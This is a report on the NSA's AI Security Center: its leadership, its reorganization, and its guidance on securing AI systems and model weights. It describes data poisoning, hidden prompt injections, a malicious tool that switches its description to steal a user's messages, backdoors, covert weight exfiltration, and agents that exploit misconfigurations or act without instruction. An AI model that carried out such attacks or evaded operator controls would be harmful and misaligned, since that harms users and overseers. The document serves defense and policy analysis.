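# The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and its leaders since 2023

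## How the Center was founded and who has led it

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC, or the Center) is an office of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced it in September 2023. Its staff look for ways foreign governments could attack or steal AI systems, and they advise the military, its suppliers and AI companies on how to prevent this. By October 2026 the NSA was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC).

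In an October 2026 press release, the NSA (2026) grouped its two missions under cryptology. One is foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals abroad. The other is cybersecurity, which for the NSA means above all defending national security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and related cryptology.

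The NSA advises private companies on defense mainly because its spying produces knowledge that defenders need. Analysts who watch a foreign hacking unit may learn which American firms it is targeting and how it gets in. Many of those firms belong to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military, and they keep weapons designs on networks that the NSA does not run. To protect the designs, the agency has to tell the companies what it knows. It does much of this through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified hub where, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*, government and private experts trade information about hacking threats, often in real time. Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, said in May 2026 that the hub was working with 1,900 private entities. This work can conflict with the agency's spying, because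 when the NSA helps a company repair a software flaw, NSA hackers can no longer use that flaw abroad.

### The announcement of September 28, 2023

Nakasone announced the Center at the National Press Club in Washington. The NSA had recently finished a study of AI security. Breaking Defense reported that the study concluded adversaries were moving quickly to exploit vulnerabilities in American and allied AI systems. According to the Associated Press's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

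The Center was to be the NSA's "focal point" for AI security and to bring together the agency's existing work. Nakasone directed it to draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The purpose was to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. The Center would also help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property. Its partners would include companies, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and some foreign governments.

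The duties Nakasone listed are advisory, and none would let the Center give orders to a company. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), a Defense Department news report, describes an entity that would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems, but nothing in Nakasone's quoted remarks goes that far. Even for those systems, the power to issue binding directives belongs to the NSA's director, who is also the government's National Manager for them.

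Nakasone said that the United States led in AI but should not take its lead for granted. He said adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades, and he expected them to try to "co-opt our advances in AI" and to corrupt the way the country uses the technology. He particularly emphasized Beijing. Co-opting covers theft, including of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while corrupting means tampering with systems the United States relies on. The press accounts record no specific attack on an American AI system that would support his warning.

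Nakasone placed the Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because, he said, AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility." This let the new office work with companies in an unclassified setting, using relationships the Collaboration Center had already built. But the office started low in the hierarchy. The head of the Collaboration Center, the cybersecurity director and the deputy director all ranked between its chief and the director of the NSA.

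### What counts as AI security

Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing." The Center has since been renamed, and its public page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, repeats this definition with only the term for AI changed.

- *Learning the wrong thing.* The Air Force trains a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. An attacker slips doctored photographs into the training data, and the model learns to label one type of launcher as a truck. Specialists call this data poisoning.
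- *Doing the wrong thing.* An AI assistant reads an officer's email and can send replies. An attacker hides an instruction in an incoming message, and the assistant forwards the officer's files to a stranger. This is prompt injection.
- *Revealing the wrong thing.* A contractor trains a chatbot on confidential maintenance records. An outsider questions it patiently until it repeats passages from them.

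The definition also lists what needs protecting (training data, models, their abilities and their whole life cycle) and the threats to it (digital attacks, theft and damage). The NSA treats this as an extension of secure software development. Unlike in ordinary cybersecurity, a defender must also guard the data and the training process, because an attacker who corrupts either can change what the finished system does without changing its code.

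An AI system can also do the wrong thing without an attacker, and it is unclear whether the 2023 formula covers that case. In October 2026 the Center and other agencies issued guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend. This suggests that the Center's scope in practice is somewhat broader than Nakasone described, since his description was almost entirely about foreign adversaries.

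### The chiefs of the Center and the officials above them

Tahira Mammen is the only chief named in public sources. She has led the Center since December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association. She has also been identified as acting chief. The biography lists her as chief and gives no date for any change in title.

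Mammen has bachelor's degrees in Russian linguistics and mathematics from Bryn Mawr College and a master's in statistics from Rice University. She joined the NSA in 2005 through a development program for cryptologic mathematicians, then spent more than a decade in computer network operations, which includes hacking foreign networks, as an analyst and a leader of innovation projects. Just before taking over the Center, she was cybersecurity director at NSA Texas, one of the agency's regional sites.

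The record lists no chief between the announcement and December 2023, and no successor to her. INSA's biography is undated, so it doesn't show whether she still held the post in late 2026. The Center's own page doesn't list a chief, and neither does the NSA's 2025 public list of leaders, which covered only the most senior posts. These omissions reveal little, since intelligence agencies often leave the heads of smaller offices off public lists.

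Mammen's post is easily confused with Vinh Nguyen's. The National Cryptologic Foundation's profile *Vinh X. Nguyen* describes him as the NSA's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. His job was to speed up the NSA's own use of AI while keeping that use lawful and protecting privacy. The two roles overlap somewhat, because INSA also credits Mammen with driving the agency's adoption of secure AI.

The table gives the line of authority from the Center upward.

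| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of the Center | Nobody publicly named | September to December 2023 |
| | Tahira Mammen | From December 2023; no public end date or successor |
| NSA cybersecurity director | Rob Joyce | Until March 2024 |
| | Dave Luber | April 2024 to May 2025 |
| | No permanent director; David Imbordino acting from early 2026 | Mid-2025 to about June 2026 |
| | David Imbordino | Selection reported by June 2, 2026 |
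| NSA deputy director | Wendy Noble | 2023 to April 2025 |
| | Sheila Thomas (acting) | 2025 |
| | Tim Kosiba | From January 9, 2026 |
| NSA director | Gen. Paul Nakasone | May 4, 2018 to February 2, 2024 |
| | Gen. Timothy Haugh | February 2, 2024 to April 3, 2025 |
| | Lt. Gen. William Hartman (performing the duties) | April 3, 2025 to March 2026 |
| | Gen. Joshua Rudd | From March 2026 |

The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. The director is therefore responsible for electronic spying, cyber defense and cyber attack, and the Center is a very small part of the job.

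Haugh, an Air Force general who had been Nakasone's deputy at Cyber Command, succeeded him four months after the announcement. He spoke about the Center at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2024, and Clark reported his remarks in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. Haugh said the Center was valuable for securing the technology, which included both protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly." Clark described the Center as "paying dividends." The Center had by then published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, but the reported remarks include no measure of its effect.

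The Trump administration removed Haugh in April 2025, after little more than a year. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Noble, the civilian deputy director, lost her post at the same time, and that the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, criticized the firing. Lieutenant General William Hartman then performed the director's duties for almost a year.

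Filling the deputy's post took nearly as long. In August 2025 the NSA announced Joe Francescon, a former NSA analyst, as its 21st deputy director (*National Security Agency Announces Mr. Joseph "Joe" Francescon*, 2025). The administration turned him down in December, according to DefenseScoop, and in January the NSA announced Kosiba, also as the 21st. The cybersecurity directorate had no permanent head for about a year after Luber retired. For most of a year, the posts of director, deputy director and cybersecurity director all lacked a permanent holder. The Record also reported that thousands of career staff left as the administration pressed the agency to shrink its workforce. The number who worked at the Center is not public.

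The NSA (2026) announced Kosiba's appointment as deputy director on January 9. He is the agency's senior civilian and oversees strategy, policy and the other civilian leaders. He had spent more than thirty years in government, much of it on the NSA's hacking side. He was a technical director in Tailored Access Operations, the agency's elite hacking group, and later led the group when it was called Computer Network Operations. Luber had also held a senior post in Tailored Access Operations, according to INSA's *Dave Luber*. Mammen had spent a decade in network operations, so three people in the Center's chain of command had backgrounds in network hacking, which fits the Center's promise to bring "a hacker mindset to defense."

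The NSA then chose permanent cybersecurity leaders. *NSA Selects David Imbordino, Holly Baroody to Lead Cybersecurity Directorate* (Smith, 2026) relayed The Record's news of the two appointments on June 2. The Record also reported that Bruce Jones, a career NSA official, was the new head of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which placed him directly above the AI Security Center.

Rudd, an Army general, is a Special Forces officer who had been deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, according to the NSA biography *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. The biography gives his start date as director as March 20, 2026, while some lists give March 16. Neither he nor Hartman seems to have spoken publicly about the Center specifically. At his confirmation hearing in January, Rudd spoke in general terms and said his "first priority is speed." Kosiba's best-known statement on AI, from August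 2026, was about the NSA's wish for access to AI companies' models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Turner gave the clearest recent endorsement of the Center from the agency's senior leadership. In May 2026 he placed it and the Collaboration Center at the forefront of the agency's work, though the remarks The Record quoted were mostly about the Collaboration Center and how the NSA was trying to understand AI models.

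### The reorganization and the new name

In September 2026 Rudd told the NSA's workforce that he was reorganizing the agency around five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), which is based on anonymous sources. Rudd allowed 30 days to start putting the changes in place, and a former official expected the five centers to be fully operational by January 2027.

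The plan was unfinished when he announced it. In *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, Francis (2026) cited a Washington Post report in which a former official said the leaders would "rush into reversible decisions" in case they were wrong. Officials told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba knew the changes would "break things."

The NSA's past reorganizations give some reason for doubt. The last overhaul of this size, NSA21, began in 2016 and merged the agency's offensive and defensive organizations. Many current and former officials regard it as a failure that added to the confusion. In 2019 the NSA again set up a separate Cybersecurity Directorate, which came to include the Collaboration Center and therefore the Center. The agency's leadership abandoned a later plan, EVO25, before it reached the stage of consolidating offices.

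Nakasone broadly favored the reorganization. At a conference on October 6, he called it "probably necessary," Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*. He found it hard to imagine the NSA not changing when the world had changed so much, and pointed to the speed of attacks. When he took command in 2018, an intruder needed hours to move from the first compromised machine to others; by 2025 the average was 29 minutes. He had reservations about how the reorganization would be carried out. He also worried about staff, citing figures that half of the government's national security workforce was over 50 and 13.5% could retire at once. Nakasone now sits on the board of OpenAI, so he has an interest in how the government organizes its AI work. In Otto's account, he did not discuss what should happen to the Center he had founded.

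The Center's name changed because the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official vocabulary in autumn 2026. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, while the official term covers whatever the government used to call AI. The Commerce Department's AI testing body also changed its name, and both new names appear in the NSA's press release of October 20.

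There is no sign that the Center's duties changed with its name. Much of its page reads like the founding text with some words replaced. The page still uses the future tense for the Center's location ("will be located" within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center), three years after Nakasone put it there.

That makes the page weak evidence of whether the AI mission center has absorbed the Center. No public document shows that it has. In the October 20 release the Center still acted under its own name, and the NSA website's menu still listed it under the Collaboration Center. But websites lag behind reorganizations, and the rollout had hardly begun. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported that it was expected to start in October. Matishak wrote that the future of the Collaboration Center itself was unclear. He also wrote that the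 mission centers would replace the existing directorates, while other accounts left open whether the centers would be placed above the directorates.

If Nakasone's 2023 reasoning still holds, the Center fits best in the cybersecurity mission center, and the AI mission center would concentrate on the NSA's own use of AI. But an AI chief with a January deadline might well want the agency's existing AI security specialists. The Center's placement matters for its standing because each of the five mission directors is to have roughly the authority of a deputy director, far more than anyone who has run the Center has had.

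No public report appears to name that AI chief either. Matishak's sources said in mid-September that the NSA had already chosen someone and might announce the name internally within a day. Francis, writing the same day, found it unclear whether anyone had filled the five posts.

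## The 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and what followed

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is an eleven-page set of best practices that the Center released on April 15, 2024, a little over six months after Nakasone announced the office. The Center wrote it with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads cyber defense for civilian government and critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom also co-wrote it. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

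The guidance is for organizations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else. The NSA said it was meant to support owners of national security systems and companies in the defense industrial base. Despite its broad title, it doesn't cover a company whose employees use a chatbot on the vendor's servers, because the vendor is deploying the system. For advice on designing and developing AI systems, the agencies referred readers to guidelines that they and other partners had published in November 2023.

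### The three parts of the guidance

The first part covers the deployment environment, the computers and networks around the model. Organizations usually install AI on existing networks, so someone who breaks into the network may reach the model without attacking it directly. The agencies want the person responsible for the organization's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system's too, which makes it less likely that two departments will each leave the system to the other. They also want the buyer to demand a threat model from the developer, a written account of how attackers might attack the system. A catalog of trusted data sources helps keep poisoned data out of any further training.

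Most of the technical measures in this part limit how far an intruder can get. The organization runs the model in a sandbox, a walled-off environment on the server, and sets its firewalls to allow only listed connections. It encrypts sensitive data and uses phishing-resistant logins. The agencies recommend planning as if a breach has already happened, an approach called zero trust, so they also want the organization to be able to block a suspicious user immediately or, in a major incident, cut every inbound connection.

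The second part, on continuously protecting the system, starts from the premise that "models are software." A model file can contain malicious code, and even one that doesn't may have weaknesses. The agencies therefore advise organizations to confirm where each file came from, inspect it in a separate zone before using it, and test it again after any modification. Organizations should also be able to return quickly to the last good version if an update causes problems. The interfaces that other programs use to reach the model need authentication and checks on all input, since prompt injection arrives as ordinary input. Logs should cover inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. They can record attempts to extract confidential data, because an outsider has to query the model to get it. This part also includes measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

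The third part covers daily operation and maintenance. Users get only the access their roles require. Administrators need extra authentication and dedicated workstations, because someone who stole an administrator's account could alter the model itself. Outside experts should try to break into the system before it goes live, since they may notice what the staff have overlooked. The agencies' references on such testing include a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" A new version of the model needs a full evaluation, because it may behave differently from the old one. The organization should also keep backups that nobody can alter, and delete leftover models and encryption keys so that they cannot be recovered.

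Much of this advice is ordinary computer security. The agencies tie many of the measures to a general baseline that CISA wrote with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This helps companies with competent security teams, which will already know most of the work. The advice is least precise where AI differs from other software. The agencies recommend "validation and sanitization" of inputs to counter prompt injection but give no method, and they recommend AI-specific scanners for malicious code "if and when available."

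### An invented example: the gearbox company

A hypothetical defense contractor makes gearboxes for military helicopters and has forty years of engineering drawings on its servers. It installs an outside developer's language model on those servers so that engineers can ask which housings use a certain bearing.

The security team first computes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the one the developer signed. If an attacker has swapped the file on a download site, the codes differ and the installation stops. But the check can't detect tampering that happened before the developer signed the model, because the signature is still valid.

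Next, the team opens the file on a machine isolated from the company's network. Some model files can run hidden code when loaded, but on this machine the code can't reach any company data or send anything out. The team also questions the model for a week. This probably won't reveal a backdoor, a behavior that an attacker has trained the model to show only after a certain phrase, because the testers would have to guess the phrase.

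The model then runs behind a login, and the search tool fetches only drawings that the engineer using it is allowed to open. A stolen password is no longer enough to get in, and an employee on one program can't browse another program's designs. If a supplier sends a drawing with a line of invisible text instructing the model to send other drawings to an outside address, the firewall blocks the connection. But if the hidden text instructs the model to misstate a tolerance, neither the firewall nor the access rules help, because the wrong answer goes to an engineer who is allowed to see it.

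Logging helps stop thieves who have legitimate access. If an account requests 3,000 drawings one night, for example, an alert lets the team block it after the first few hundred. An employee who takes five drawings a day from her own project would be harder to detect, because her requests would look like normal work.

A year later the developer releases a new version. The team repeats the hash check and the isolated tests, runs the full evaluation, and keeps the old version in case the new one gives worse answers. Going back to the old version would restore the service, but it would not recover stolen drawings or remove a backdoor that was there from the start. When the company retires the system, it destroys the encryption keys, the stored data and any copy of the model it trained further on its own drawings. This prevents a buyer of the used drives from finding anything, but it does not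 erase copies that left the building earlier.

### Data security and industrial equipment

The largest gap in the example is that the model may already have been bad when the developer signed it. The Center addressed this problem in *AI Data Security*, which it released on May 22, 2025, with the same partners except the Canadian agency. The agencies list ten practices, including tracking where data came from, signing every revision, encrypting data, controlling access and erasing drives securely. They also discuss three risks at length: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate.

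The agencies' account of the supply chain shows that an attack can be cheap. Some large image datasets list web addresses instead of containing the pictures themselves. If a listed site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures, which anyone who later downloads the dataset will receive. Citing research from 2023, the agencies put the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can make edits just before a copy is made, when editors have no time to undo them. The research suggested that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

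As a partial defense, the publisher of a dataset can attach a hash to each picture so that downloaders can discard any that no longer match. Wikipedia could also copy its pages in random order. Text and pictures scraped straight from the open web have no trusted original to compare with, and the agencies advise organizations that can't check such data to avoid it for now. They acknowledge that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor." They also suggest using speed to tell drift from an attack, since drift tends to be slow and an attack abrupt, but this rule is rough because a patient attacker can be slow too.

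For the gearbox company, the 2025 advice would add a certificate from the developer that the model's training data contained nothing known to be compromised. The certificate wouldn't rule out compromises the developer didn't know about. The company should also protect the model's answers as strictly as the drawings behind them. If the model turns out to be poisoned, the company can't repair it by diluting the bad examples with good ones, a standard remedy that works only during training.

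CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on December 3, extended the advice to operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as dams and water plants. CISA and the Australian agency led the work, and the Center was one of seven collaborators, including German and Dutch agencies. The four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether there is a business case for AI in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

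The agencies expect the AI used near the machinery to be mostly predictive models, which can spot early signs that equipment is failing. Language models mostly belong in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Several of the listed risks do not involve an attacker. A model may lose accuracy after the plant changes its production process. False alarms may wear operators out, and operators who rely on the AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

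### Agents and incidents

The guidance of 2026 is mainly about agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American and other partners, sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. In *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it the Five Eyes' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. In its summary, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) told organizations to introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The NSA (2026) announced its part on April 30 under the agency's name, and it is unclear how much of the work the Center did.

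On May 20 the NSA (2026) named the Center as the source of guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common message format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The protocol lets an AI assistant use outside tools such as databases and code repositories. The Center reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) that many implementations "omit authentication entirely." It also warned that a tool can often gain new abilities after the user has approved it, without a new request for approval.

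In one demonstration, researchers connected an AI assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious tool of their own. The malicious tool had a harmless description at installation, then switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the assistant to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The Center recommends choosing tools that are still maintained, auditing their code by the strictest available standard, and running them locally where possible.

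If the gearbox company used this protocol to connect its search assistant to email, the supplier's invisible text might cause drawings to be sent out through a channel the firewall allows. The Center wrote that established defenses do not adequately address the new risks of agents. That is a fair criticism of its own 2024 guidance, which relied heavily on those defenses.

In October 2026 the Center turned to agents that misbehave without any attacker. It wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with CISA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which is part of NIST. The document is meant to help AI companies prevent, prepare for and respond to incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorized. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

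The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Examples could include an agent making an unauthorized payment or breaking into another company's computers during a test. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. If an attacker's hidden prompt caused the action, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore leaves out such attacks, which Nakasone founded the Center to counter.

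The agencies arrange their ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyze evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
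| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Many of the technical controls resemble those in the 2024 guidance, such as minimal access and a strict list of permitted network connections. Others are specific to agents. Operators should state the limits of each task in the agent's instructions, keep agents from communicating outside intended channels, and have a quick way to stop them. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities," as an intruder would. In 2024 the Center had asked organizations to assume that an intruder was already on the network.

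### Whether organizations follow the advice

The Center's advice is not binding by itself. The agencies offered the 2024 guidance "as is" and without warranty, and they describe the October 2026 practices as voluntary. In its press release, the NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[d]" all organizations using AI to adopt the practices, a much broader group than the document's main audience. The NSA's director could make such advice binding on national security systems by issuing a directive, while requirements for contractors usually come through their contracts. The Pentagon's contracts with companies that hold sensitive unclassified information already include cybersecurity rules. These overlap with the Center's advice on matters such as access control and logging, so a contractor that keeps good logs may be doing so only because its contract requires it.

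A day after the 2024 guidance was released, H-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, sent it to members in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) and advised them to become familiar with it. Hospitals' security staff therefore had a chance to read the guidance, but this is not evidence that hospitals adopted it.

The best evidence on compliance is indirect and discouraging. The NSA has teams that attack networks to test them, review defenses, or hunt for intruders. Its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (September 2026) reports that these teams still find default settings, poor separation between parts of a network, and inadequate monitoring. The 2024 guidance warned against much the same failings. However, the finding is about networks in general, and the NSA did not report how common the problems are or whether they have become rarer. The many tool connections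 without authentication also suggest poor compliance, although most of the developers who built them were not the people the Center was addressing in 2024.

Organizations also seem underprepared for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, wrote that not many had updated their response plans to cover AI. He is a lawyer who advises companies on such plans, and he gave no figures. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026, and the resulting report discusses gaps in preparedness and response. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, future work includes updating the institute's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

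Cost may be part of the explanation. The 2024 guidance calls for outside penetration tests, special hardware for storing keys and continuous monitoring, which a large contractor can afford but a forty-person machine shop probably can't. The agencies acknowledged that a secure setup depends on money and expertise, and they ended with eight particularly important measures, but they didn't say which a small company should do first. The NSA's September 2026 guide is more helpful here because it sorts its measures into tiers and starts with quick improvements. The agency also says it checked those measures against AI-generated attack plans, though it published no detailed results.

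None of the Center's guidance documents includes a measure of its effect, such as the number of organizations that adopted a practice or the number of attacks it stopped. Prevented attacks are hard to count, but the NSA could measure adoption through its testing teams, which already examine the kinds of networks the Center writes for. They could record how many of the AI systems they encounter run in a sandbox or keep usable logs.

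## Protecting model weights from theft

A gearbox maker that uses a language model can replace a lost copy, but the weights may be the whole product of the company that trained it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, training a leading model takes months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing. A thief who copies the weights needs none of this, and can run the model, train it further or sell access to it for little more than the price of the computers.

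The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and share copies that the developer can't recall. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a rival state that stole the weights could erase what might be years of national technological advantage.

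According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company whose weights are copied still has the originals and may never notice the theft, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet.

### How long a theft takes

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy it. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying would take about 93 days. Compressing the file first would shorten the copying time, and the last column shows the times for a file compressed to a quarter of its size.

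| Outgoing speed | Full file | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A limit on outgoing data therefore gives defenders more time to detect a theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into the server and reached the unencrypted weights, but must send them out slowly to escape notice. The paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If so, a security team that spots the leak on day 60 of a 93-day transfer has prevented most of the damage, but without monitoring the limit only delays it. The limit need not disrupt a server that returns only text, because one megabit per second is roughly 20,000 words per second.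 A server that returns video would need far more bandwidth.

The limit also has to cover the data center's total outgoing traffic. If it applies to each server separately, an attacker who controls a hundred servers can take a different piece from each and steal all the weights in about 22 hours. But the legitimate traffic of a popular service far exceeds one megabit per second, and a thief can hide pieces of the weights in seemingly ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the system's answers for such hidden data, to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

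None of this stops an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive. A drive that writes one gigabyte (eight gigabits) per second could copy the whole model in about 17 minutes, and the data would never cross the network. Someone could also steal the storage hardware. Encryption makes the weights on stolen hardware unreadable if the keys are stored elsewhere, but a model ordinarily needs decrypted weights to run, so an intruder on the live machine may still be able to read them.

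### The 2024 measures and RAND's security levels

A short passage in the Center's April 2024 guidance on deploying AI advises organizations to harden the interfaces other programs use to access model weights, for example by returning only the data a task requires. It also advises them to protect the hardware where feasible, by switching off communication features they don't need and guarding against side channels, such as electromagnetic emissions that reveal what a chip is doing. It recommends aggressively isolating the stored weights in a protected vault or a highly restricted part of the network.

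This is sensible advice for a contractor with one purchased model. A laboratory that trains models is in a harder position because its researchers continually produce new versions and need the weights for their daily work. It also has secrets that a storage vault doesn't protect, such as its training methods. The measures are still relevant to the computers that answer customers' requests, because in running them a developer most resembles the organizations the Center was addressing. *CloakLM* describes training clusters as purpose-built and fairly tightly controlled, while the computers that serve customers include rented chips and shared data centers in many places.

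In May 2024, RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that dealt directly with the laboratories. It describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as using stolen passwords or unknown software flaws. Others involve bribing or coercing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, or entering the building. A limit on outgoing data would not stop several of these.

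RAND also defined five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* restates:

- *Level 1* can probably stop amateurs.
- *Level 2* can probably stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- *Level 3* can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- *Level 4* can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, a group that includes the best state hacking agencies.
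- *Level 5* could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

The companies' public promises mostly fall short of protecting weights against a state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3, and others have made no public security commitments. Actual defenses could be better or worse than promised.

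Research since 2024 has concentrated on the upper levels. The checks on a model's answers are meant to help move a system from level 3 to level 4. *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware that would itself protect weights where the secure areas in today's chips are not enough. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides the work needed for level 5 into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. The software work alone is very large because leading laboratories may depend on billions of lines of code. IFP wants the NSA and CISA to give AI companies better techniques for auditing that code.

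### The AI security playbook in Congress

Congress first put the Center into law in December 2024, more than a year after Nakasone announced it. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, available in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish the Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where it already was. The director may not close it for three years, and must send the intelligence committees a report explaining why before closing it. The statute is relevant to the 2026 reorganization because it specifies the Center's location as well as requiring its existence.

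Under the 2024 law, the Center's main functions were to provide guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" and to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. Congress defined counter-AI as extracting information about a system's behavior or characteristics, or learning to manipulate it, in order to subvert it or a neighboring system. It is unclear whether that definition covers simply copying the weights. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) reported that NSA officials already wanted to work with AI companies against theft. The director could assign the Center other functions, but Congress had not yet required any work on theft.

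On June 11, 2025, four House members, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). The bill would require the NSA's director, acting through the Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting AI technology, explicitly including model weights, from theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. The NSA would also have to identify any security levels that developers could not reach without substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. NSA staff would visit laboratories, interview experts and work with a federally funded research center that had studied the problem, a description that fits RAND.

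The idea then appeared in several bills in Congress. The House's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 had a section headed "AI security playbook," according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker. In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, FedScoop reported. MeriTalk reported that it called for strategies on vetting staff, controlling network access and counterintelligence. Congress had not passed that bill by February 2026, when AGORA last collected its text.

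U.S. Congress (2025) enacted section 6601 of the annual defense act on December 18. The section makes guidance against theft by foreign states one of the Center's legal functions, but drops much of the playbook.

| | House bill, June 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
| Thieves | States and other highly resourced actors | States only |
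| Government's role | Study which security levels need it, and a government-run project | No provision |
| Work with companies | Director must consult developers and visit facilities | Director may collaborate, on a voluntary basis |
| Deadline | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | Public version, with an optional classified annex | Director must publish, but may do so at a classified level |

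The guidance must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on those that ordinary computer systems do not share. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would most help a foreign state, and set out strategies for detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. Section 6601 does not mention weights by name, but they clearly fall within the "artificial intelligence technologies" it protects.

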